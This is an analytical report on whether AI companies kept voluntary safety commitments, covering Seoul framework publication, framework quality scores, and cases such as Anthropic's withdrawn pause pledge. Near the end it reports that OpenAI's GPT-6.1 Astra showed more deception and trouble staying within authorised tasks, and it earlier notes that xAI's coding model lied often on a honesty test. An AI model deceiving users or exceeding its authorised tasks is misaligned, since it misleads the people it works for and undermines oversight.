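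Later in 2025 Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for publishing a web page that matched its actions to its promises. In July 2026 Anthropic still published an account of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. The account's sections on risk assessment, cybersecurity and public reporting cited the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct, but not the White House commitments. Many of the practices it described, such as outside red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws, would still help to meet the White House commitments. Anthropic also had a separate framework for complying with laws such as California's SB 53. The White House text doesn't specify whether a state law can replace the commitments, or who decides when it has.

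Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence three weeks before Biden left office, so their scores can't show whether companies complied less once the officials who had obtained the promises were gone. Scoring the same companies again on the same 30 indicators would help answer that, as long as the researchers distinguished companies that had stopped a practice from those that had only stopped publishing evidence of it.

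## Checking the 2024 Seoul AI commitments against published documents

The Seoul commitments restate all eight White House commitments in shortened form. They also add a requirement to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris, which opened on February 10, 2025. Anyone can check whether a signatory did so. It is harder to judge whether the framework is specific enough to test, and harder still to find out whether the company follows it.

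### What the signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on May 21, 2024. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, each signatory must set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduces them. A danger threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. For example, Anthropic's framework has one for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes this passage and similar ones from other companies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

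A signatory must also explain how it chose its thresholds, give examples of situations that would pose an intolerable risk, and set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If it can't keep the risk below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model. According to a note to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a company that sets a very vague threshold has arguably not done what it promised.

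Other parts of the text give companies more discretion. Companies promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself when these exceptions apply. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with less advanced models could argue that it has nothing to assess, even though it signed a promise to publish a framework.

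Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original 16 signatories on February 7, 2025, according to MLex (2025). Their documents were due three days later, when the summit opened, but only Nvidia and Magic published one.

### Who published a framework

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original 16 signatories. Nine days after the deadline it announced that ten of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

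The ten include companies that published nothing and companies whose frameworks the Midas Project found incomplete. METR's counts separate the two groups. In March 2025, METR (2025) analysed nine frameworks in addition to the three it had already studied, for a total of 12. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had 12 in December. Apparently no signatory published its first framework between those dates, and the March count must have included xAI's unfinished draft.

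The last column of the table comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers only seven of the 20 signatories. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI.

| Signatories | By March 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Published before signing | Published, since revised | Published |
| Meta | Published | Published | Published |
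| xAI | Draft only | Published in August | Published |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver | Published | Published | Not covered |
| Magic, Nvidia (joined February 2025) | Published | Published | Not covered |
| IBM, Samsung | Partial document | Partial document | Not covered |
| Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute | Nothing | Nothing | Not covered |
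| 01.AI, MiniMax (joined February 2025) | Nothing | Nothing | Not covered |

By December 2025, 12 of 20 signatories (60%) had fulfilled the commitment. Counting IBM and Samsung would raise the rate to 70%, but IBM only summarised its existing practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both as failures. Only nine of the original 16 signatories (56%) had a finished framework by March 2025.

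xAI was the tenth. It published an eight-page draft in February 2025, as 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* recounts. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the draft as largely placeholders. xAI set itself a new deadline of May 10 for the final version and missed that too, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Fortune (2025) quoted Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, who called this "reckless".

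xAI's finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated August 20, more than six months after the Seoul deadline and 102 days after the deadline xAI had set itself. The company replaced it that December with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with a California law, and another version took effect on June 30, 2026. Anyone who checked only in December 2025 would have missed the delay and given xAI the same mark as Anthropic, which published its first framework in September 2023.

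### Two companies that still had nothing

Mistral and Z.ai had still not published frameworks in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral, a French company, missed a deadline tied to a summit in its own country. It has signed the EU's code of practice for AI models, which requires companies to give regulators a framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

Z.ai did answer the Future of Life Institute's questions. It confirmed that it had no official framework "yet" and said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but had not published it because the field was changing quickly. The previous edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had reported that such a plan was in development.

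Z.ai is a significant developer. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company announced it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It released the weights after testing with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

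Z.ai's delay resembles what the Seoul text requires, since the company assessed a severe risk and worked on its safeguards before release. But it has published no danger threshold, so outsiders can't tell what test result, if any, would have led it to keep the weights private.

### Whether the deadline made a difference

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had frameworks before they signed, so theirs can't be credited to the Seoul commitments. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven had published a framework or a draft by March 2025.

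The timing suggests that the deadline helped. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies with frameworks and found that over half had announced them that year. Since METR had already counted 12 by March, most of the 2025 announcements must have come in the first three months of the year, close to the summit. Some companies might have published anyway, perhaps because European regulation was approaching, but the deadline probably at least led them to publish sooner.

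The Seoul commitments had no visible effect on Chinese companies. Nine of the 11 American signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, but none of the three Chinese ones had. The Future of Life Institute also found no frameworks at Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that hadn't signed. A promise announced by the British and South Korean governments may matter less to a company that answers mainly to regulators in Beijing. The institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai for leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. But three companies are too few to establish the reason, and answering to Beijing can't explain Mistral's failure.

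### What the frameworks require

A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. METR checked the 12 frameworks for particular elements, three of which correspond closely to the Seoul text. Nine frameworks set danger thresholds based on what a model can do, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six had all three elements (those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and Cohere's had none.

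Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, but only six of them included the main things they had promised. By July 2026, four of those six (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute.

METR recorded whether an element was present, not how much it required. For example, Amazon's framework counts as having thresholds, but if a model crosses one, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", a phrase that could describe almost any response.

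In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the same 12 companies' frameworks in more detail, scoring each on 65 weighted criteria. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 judgements, so critics can check them. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. An imaginary company that matched the best-scoring company on every criterion would get 54%.

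| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what could go wrong | 16% | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Who decides and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on known dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. Every company scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For the danger that people lose control of an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of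 risk was also zero.

### Wording that leaves the decision open

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. If a framework says that a company "may consider" a pause when a model crosses a threshold, the company complies whether it pauses or only discusses a pause and carries on. Arguably, it complies even if it does nothing, since "may" only gives permission.

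OpenAI's wording, as METR quotes it, is firmer. The company says it does not release models that reach its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But outsiders can't show that OpenAI has broken this rule without knowing what it considers sufficient.

Several companies also measure risk relative to what competitors' models already make possible. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with the best model already on sale. A new model that raises the chance to 4% adds three percentage points compared with having no AI, but only one compared with that existing model. The next company can then add another point. Each company could truthfully report a small increase while the total risk kept growing, which is why Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

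### Is the yardstick fair?

The 65 criteria are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. Engineers can use years of records to estimate how often a valve fails, but nobody has comparable records of AI models helping people to build weapons. The companies also never promised to meet aviation's standards. The Seoul text doesn't mention a chief risk officer, so a zero on the criterion for having one isn't evidence that a company broke its pledge.

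Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They respond with the 54% figure, which counts only what at least one AI company has already put in writing. That is a good reply to a company that calls a particular measure impossible, but the figure is weaker as a target for any single company. If two companies each satisfy a different half of the criteria, both score 50% and their combined score is 100%, even if no company could do everything at once. A combined score is nearly always well above the typical company's score, whether or not that company is negligent.

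The criteria on thresholds are the most relevant to the Seoul pledges, because the signatories promised thresholds that someone could check. Scores on those criteria are among the lowest, and that criticism doesn't depend on a comparison with nuclear power. The study leaves out the eight signatories without a full framework, and counting them as zeros would lower the median.

SaferAI's scores, like those on the White House commitments, reflect what companies have written, not how they behave. The Future of Life Institute's panel of experts also ranked Anthropic's framework first, with a B-, but this supports SaferAI's ranking only partly independently, because the panel used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The panel's grades also reflect more than documents. Z.ai got a D- for its safety framework although it hadn't published one, partly because reviewers credited it for having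 a dedicated safety team.

### Do companies follow their frameworks?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks. At the time, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to paying for outside reviews of their compliance. Much of the available evidence is the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, which asked how far each had put its framework into practice.

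| Company | Its answer in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented |
| Anthropic, Meta | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | No framework published |
| Mistral, xAI | No reply |

The institute's summary lists Google's framework as "in progress", which contradicts the company's answer in the table. Companies that chose "substantially implemented" on the form were asked to name what was still missing, but Anthropic and Meta named nothing in their published answers. OpenAI may have given a more modest answer because it has done less than Google, or because it judged itself by a stricter standard. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

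A company can truthfully answer "fully implemented" even if it has never had to keep its most important promise, which is to halt if a model reaches certain risk thresholds. Google told the institute that it had put in place everything its framework required for "the risks we have detected". If none of its models has reached a threshold that calls for a halt, Google has not yet had to choose between following its framework and releasing a product, so its compliance so far may consist mostly of running tests and writing reports.

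Outsiders have occasionally compared a company's conduct with its framework, but the results are disputed. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as highly capable at hacking. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the question before the release.

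The xAI case is easier to judge because its August 2025 framework set a numerical limit. xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they know to be false. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger is greater in such models because they often act on a user's computer without close supervision. Outsiders could spot the conflict within days, but the two sides could still argue about which models the limit covered.

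### Specificity and the Seoul record

Signatories kept the part of the Seoul commitments that had a deadline and a visible product 60% of the time. No comparable rate exists for the promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. Calculating one would require knowing how many models had crossed a danger threshold that the company's safeguards couldn't deal with, and many thresholds are too vague for anyone outside the company to tell.

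The deadline may not fully explain the 60%, since the promise with a date was also easier to keep. The record is stronger evidence that specific promises help outsiders detect breaches than that they make companies comply. Mistral and Z.ai missed a clear deadline by more than a year, and xAI released a model that appeared to breach the company's own numerical limit.

Comparing companies by how many breaches outsiders have found would also be unfair to those with precise rules. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", Gallagher could not have shown that 71.9% was too high. Other developers therefore have a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks, unless someone penalises them for vagueness too.

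## Cases in which AI companies changed, broke or kept their promises

When outsiders accused OpenAI and xAI of ignoring their own safety frameworks, both companies disputed what the rules covered. Other companies have changed their rules, published late or, less often, given up money to keep their word. Individual cases can show a company's reasons and how people reacted, but not how often companies keep their promises. The cases below are well known mostly because somebody complained, and companies that quietly keep their promises rarely make the news.

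The share of promises kept would also depend on how someone counted them. Anthropic's first safety framework contained dozens of commitments, from pausing training to giving users a way to report harmful answers. Someone who counted the framework as a single pledge would say that Anthropic dropped it, while someone who counted 50 pledges and found that the company had dropped 5 would report that it kept 90%.

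### Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build models before it could follow the safety procedures they required.

Anthropic grouped those procedures into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2. Level 3 was for a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by making biological weapons easier to build, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would test for these abilities every three months and whenever the effective computing power behind a model quadrupled. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much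 computing power to reach the danger threshold. If that warning came before the level 3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was unilateral. In a footnote, the company rejected the excuse that rivals' models were already dangerous, writing that this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk. It allowed for a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps its most notable part.

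### Changes before 2026

Anthropic's pledge became conditional well before the company dropped it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the change to a footnote in the second version, from October 2024. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the first page would have thought the pledge was as firm as before.

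Anthropic also loosened some smaller promises after missing them. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists four requirements that the company hadn't fully met by October 2024. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six. It also hadn't designed some tests to provide the sixfold safety margin, and the new version dropped that figure. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves some credit for reporting them, since outsiders would probably never have found out.

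Other promises changed shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company dropped this commitment in March 2025 because it said dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. That May it switched on its level 3 safeguards and narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that this hardly affected the risk because few employees could carry out such a theft. That may be right, but nobody can now learn whether the company would have met the stricter standard.

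Anthropic largely kept its promise to put level 3 safeguards in place, and there is some evidence that the promise had an effect. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with protections against jailbreaks that the company wouldn't otherwise have achieved, because it made many teams cooperate on a goal that some of them considered a low priority. He led the policy's 2026 rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, so he isn't neutral. But he also doubts whether the protections were worth the effort, which he would have little reason to say if he only wanted to flatter the company.

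### Version 3.0 and what replaced the pledge

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed its pause pledge. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies hadn't shown that the risk was high either. Second, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".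 Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to pass, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

Karnofsky adds that the pledge was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. Still, this pressure is a serious problem for any pledge that leaves a company to decide whether it has to pause its own work.

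| Version | If safeguards aren't ready | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | Only in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Report the risks and explain any decision to go ahead | Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its closest rivals have strong safeguards |
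| 3.1 to 3.4 (from April 2026) | As in 3.0, with a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | As in 3.0 |

The remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic and a careless rival both built such a model in the same month, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no lead and its rival would have no strong safeguards. This is close to the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for, and it shows the general weakness of conditional pledges.

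Anthropic replaced the pause pledge with a promise to publish two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks that other developers already create, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Version 3.0 required outside review only for reports that cover a highly capable model and omit important information.

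The other document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic explicitly doesn't treat as hard commitments. By April 2026 the company had met two of them, by launching ambitious research projects on security and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, so this is weak evidence about whether the company will meet the harder goals.

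Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They noted that Anthropic hadn't weakened any safeguard already in place, and that no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to go ahead. They still worried that the company would be "grading its own homework".

### Revisions after February 2026

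Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8. In April it added that it remained free to pause in situations the policy doesn't cover, which it called a clarification. The July version says Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in those situations, but neither wording requires it to.

Another revision in April strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. The July revision partly reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic had promised to show the full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now it only had to show them to at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. It cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth.

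In April and again in July, Anthropic also changed its definition of AI that automates research. Under the July definition, a model can double the speed of AI progress without crossing the threshold. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools only bring it back to normal, the threshold isn't crossed, because Anthropic wants to detect a runaway acceleration. In version 3.0, the company used this threshold to decide which models were highly capable, so a narrower definition could postpone both compulsory outside review and the remaining promises to delay.

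### Whether it helps for one company to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the main argument for dropping the pledge, which is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

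Whether this is right depends largely on how others would respond. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if everyone continues, 12% if only the most careful developer stops, and 2% if its pause persuades everyone else to stop too. Pausing then reduces the risk only if it has more than a one-in-five chance of persuading the others. (At exactly one in five, the average risk is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12%, or 10%.) These numbers are invented. If Anthropic's own releases push rivals to move faster, stopping might reduce the risk even if nobody followed.

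Karnofsky thinks a pause would be unlikely to persuade others. Because the evidence of danger is ambiguous, he expects many people would see it as a false alarm and some companies just behind Anthropic would treat it as an opportunity. Williams and Freund are more hopeful. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted action on the wider problem. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

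By the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. But no company offered to pause first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals depend on several well-resourced companies, including some in China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

Critics reply that all this was foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge. Competition between AI developers was already intense in 2023, and Anthropic's footnote about rivals shows that it had thought about the problem. METR had developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, and in a 2023 introduction that he quotes, it warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. METR suggested an explicit exemption for that case, but Anthropic chose a much narrower one.

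Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". That fairly explains its disappointment with governments, but a company that promises to act regardless of its rivals can't treat competition as a surprise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said that Anthropic should never have published it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both of them in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and writes that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause purely because it once said it would. He objects that Anthropic benefited from people's trust in a promise it was never likely to keep.

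### Whether an amendment can break a promise

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a procedure for changing it. The board had to approve each change after consulting the Trust, and the company had to publish the new text before following it. Critics mostly don't accuse Anthropic of skipping these steps. Karnofsky argues that the company always had the right to revise the policy and that people should judge each change on its merits. But he accepts that it was easy to think Anthropic had bound itself, and he says Anthropic is responsible for this.

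The first version of Anthropic's policy favours the critics. In it, Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test, and mentioned a substantial loosening only as a response to an extreme emergency. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others raced ahead.

Some employees had also described the pledge as binding, and Habryka says they told him so more than a dozen times. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger pointed to the sentence in bold and called the conditions "very clear". Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied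 that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

Another commenter there wrote that people had relied on the pledge when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that this was probably true to some extent, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. A public survey of what Anthropic's staff believed when they joined would help settle this.

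Anthropic promised to follow whichever version of the policy was in force, and the amendment doesn't breach that promise. It also promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, and it withdrew that promise before having to act on it. If a landlord promised not to raise the rent for five years but reserved the right to update the terms, he could reasonably change the day rent is due. If he used that right to raise the rent in the third year, most tenants would say he had broken his promise, even if he gave proper notice.

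Anthropic therefore changed its pause pledge instead of keeping it in its original form. But it announced and explained the change openly, which Mowshowitz considers much better than quietly changing the policy just before releasing a dangerous model.

### Promises at OpenAI, Google and Meta

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it was spreading the work across the company. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

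OpenAI could argue that the four years don't end until July 2027 and that safety research by other teams counts. Outsiders can't check this argument, because OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it had in 2023 or how much it has since used for safety research. The percentage makes the pledge look more specific than it is. The words "to date" also make the pledge smaller than many people assumed. If OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total.

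OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also made their safety frameworks more dependent on what competitors do. Google said in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 letting it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Meta's 2025 framework applied its strictest threshold to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matched what a rival already offered might not qualify.

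In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's February 2026 decision can't have caused the changes that Google and OpenAI made a year earlier, though Anthropic's October 2024 clause came before both changes.

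Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the seven reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". These shared concerns are a reason to discount the panel's harsher judgements. The finding that the companies weakened their pledges is more secure, because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Karnofsky himself calls the move away from implied pause commitments the biggest change in version 3.0.

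In February 2025 Google also dropped its 2018 promise not to design AI for weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law, which are far harder to check than a ban. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also moved between 2024 and 2026 from banning military uses to seeking defence work.

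Google was late with a safety report too. It had promised in the White House commitments to publish a report with each significant new model, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly on March 25, 2025 and published a short account of its safety about three weeks later. Google defended itself by describing the first release as experimental, but that made little difference to people already using the model. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

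### Promises that were expensive to keep

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

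OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision seems to have set the company back only weeks. Even a few weeks matter in such a competitive market, and OpenAI had already paid to develop the model. But it might have held the model back without any pledge, because customers who let AI work unsupervised on their computers have little use for a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. It also isn't clear which public promise, if any, required the decision.

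Some people doubt the motives behind such caution. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), published on the same day as the Reuters report, asked what the companies stood to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. One possible gain is influence over regulation. But a company can make a real sacrifice and still benefit from looking responsible, and the users who avoided a deceptive model were better off whatever the company's motives.

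Anthropic lost a government contract because it kept its limits on how customers may use its models. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and that Anthropic refused over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and forfeited the contract. The Pentagon had valued the contract at up to $200 million when announcing it in 2025. Mowshowitz criticizes version 3.0 but gives Anthropic credit for this refusal, because he has more hope in a company taking a stand now than in its promise to take one later.

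Anthropic's limits were narrower than some of its supporters may have assumed. According to the institute, journalists asked chief executive Dario Amodei about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise about autonomous weapons while its technology contributed to attacks that many people would find abhorrent.

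### What the companies lost by changing their promises

Dropping the pause pledge hardly affected Anthropic's grades in the Future of Life Institute's index. The company received a C+ overall in both December 2025 and July 2026, and its safety framework still received the highest grade of any company's. Google DeepMind stayed at C and Meta rose from D to D+. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the index's table, but is still listed at C+ in the accompanying text. Small changes mean little because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the two editions, and an overall grade based on 37 indicators is a poor way to detect a single broken promise.

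The most visible reaction came nine months after the change, on November 18, 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, launched a campaign against Anthropic's reputation. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

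The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) also names Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. The list is too broad to dismiss easily as the work of one faction, but some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, so his signature doesn't independently confirm the institute's index.

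The word "quietly" does not fairly describe version 3.0, which Anthropic announced in a long public post. It fits some earlier changes better, such as the footnote that excluded insiders from the security standard. The statement also covers more than broken pledges. The Center for AI Safety objected to what it called Anthropic's "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself, and many signatories might have opposed that attempt even if the company had never promised to pause.

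There is little evidence about how staff react. Leike's resignation from OpenAI is the clearest case of a senior employee leaving after a dispute over resources for safety, and he soon joined Anthropic. Nobody has published figures showing that employees left Anthropic, or that customers stopped buying from it, because of version 3.0. Losing a few researchers who cared about the pledge could matter more to the company than losing many ordinary customers, but outsiders would struggle to notice.

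Investors' reactions will be hard to interpret even once Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Buyers will already know that the company dropped the pledge, so the price will reflect this from the first day. Some may also value Anthropic more highly because it no longer promises to stop work on its main product while competitors carry on.

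## Outside assessors and legal penalties for AI companies' promises

Most checks on AI companies' promises rely on what the companies choose to publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work in their offices, where the assessors can see evidence that the public can't. Some laws now also let officials fine a company for breaking its own safety framework. In the earlier model, assessors make a breach easier to detect (a higher d), and fines make a proven breach more expensive (a higher L).

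### What the assessors may see and publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access". The assessors would check, among other things, whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same kind of access.

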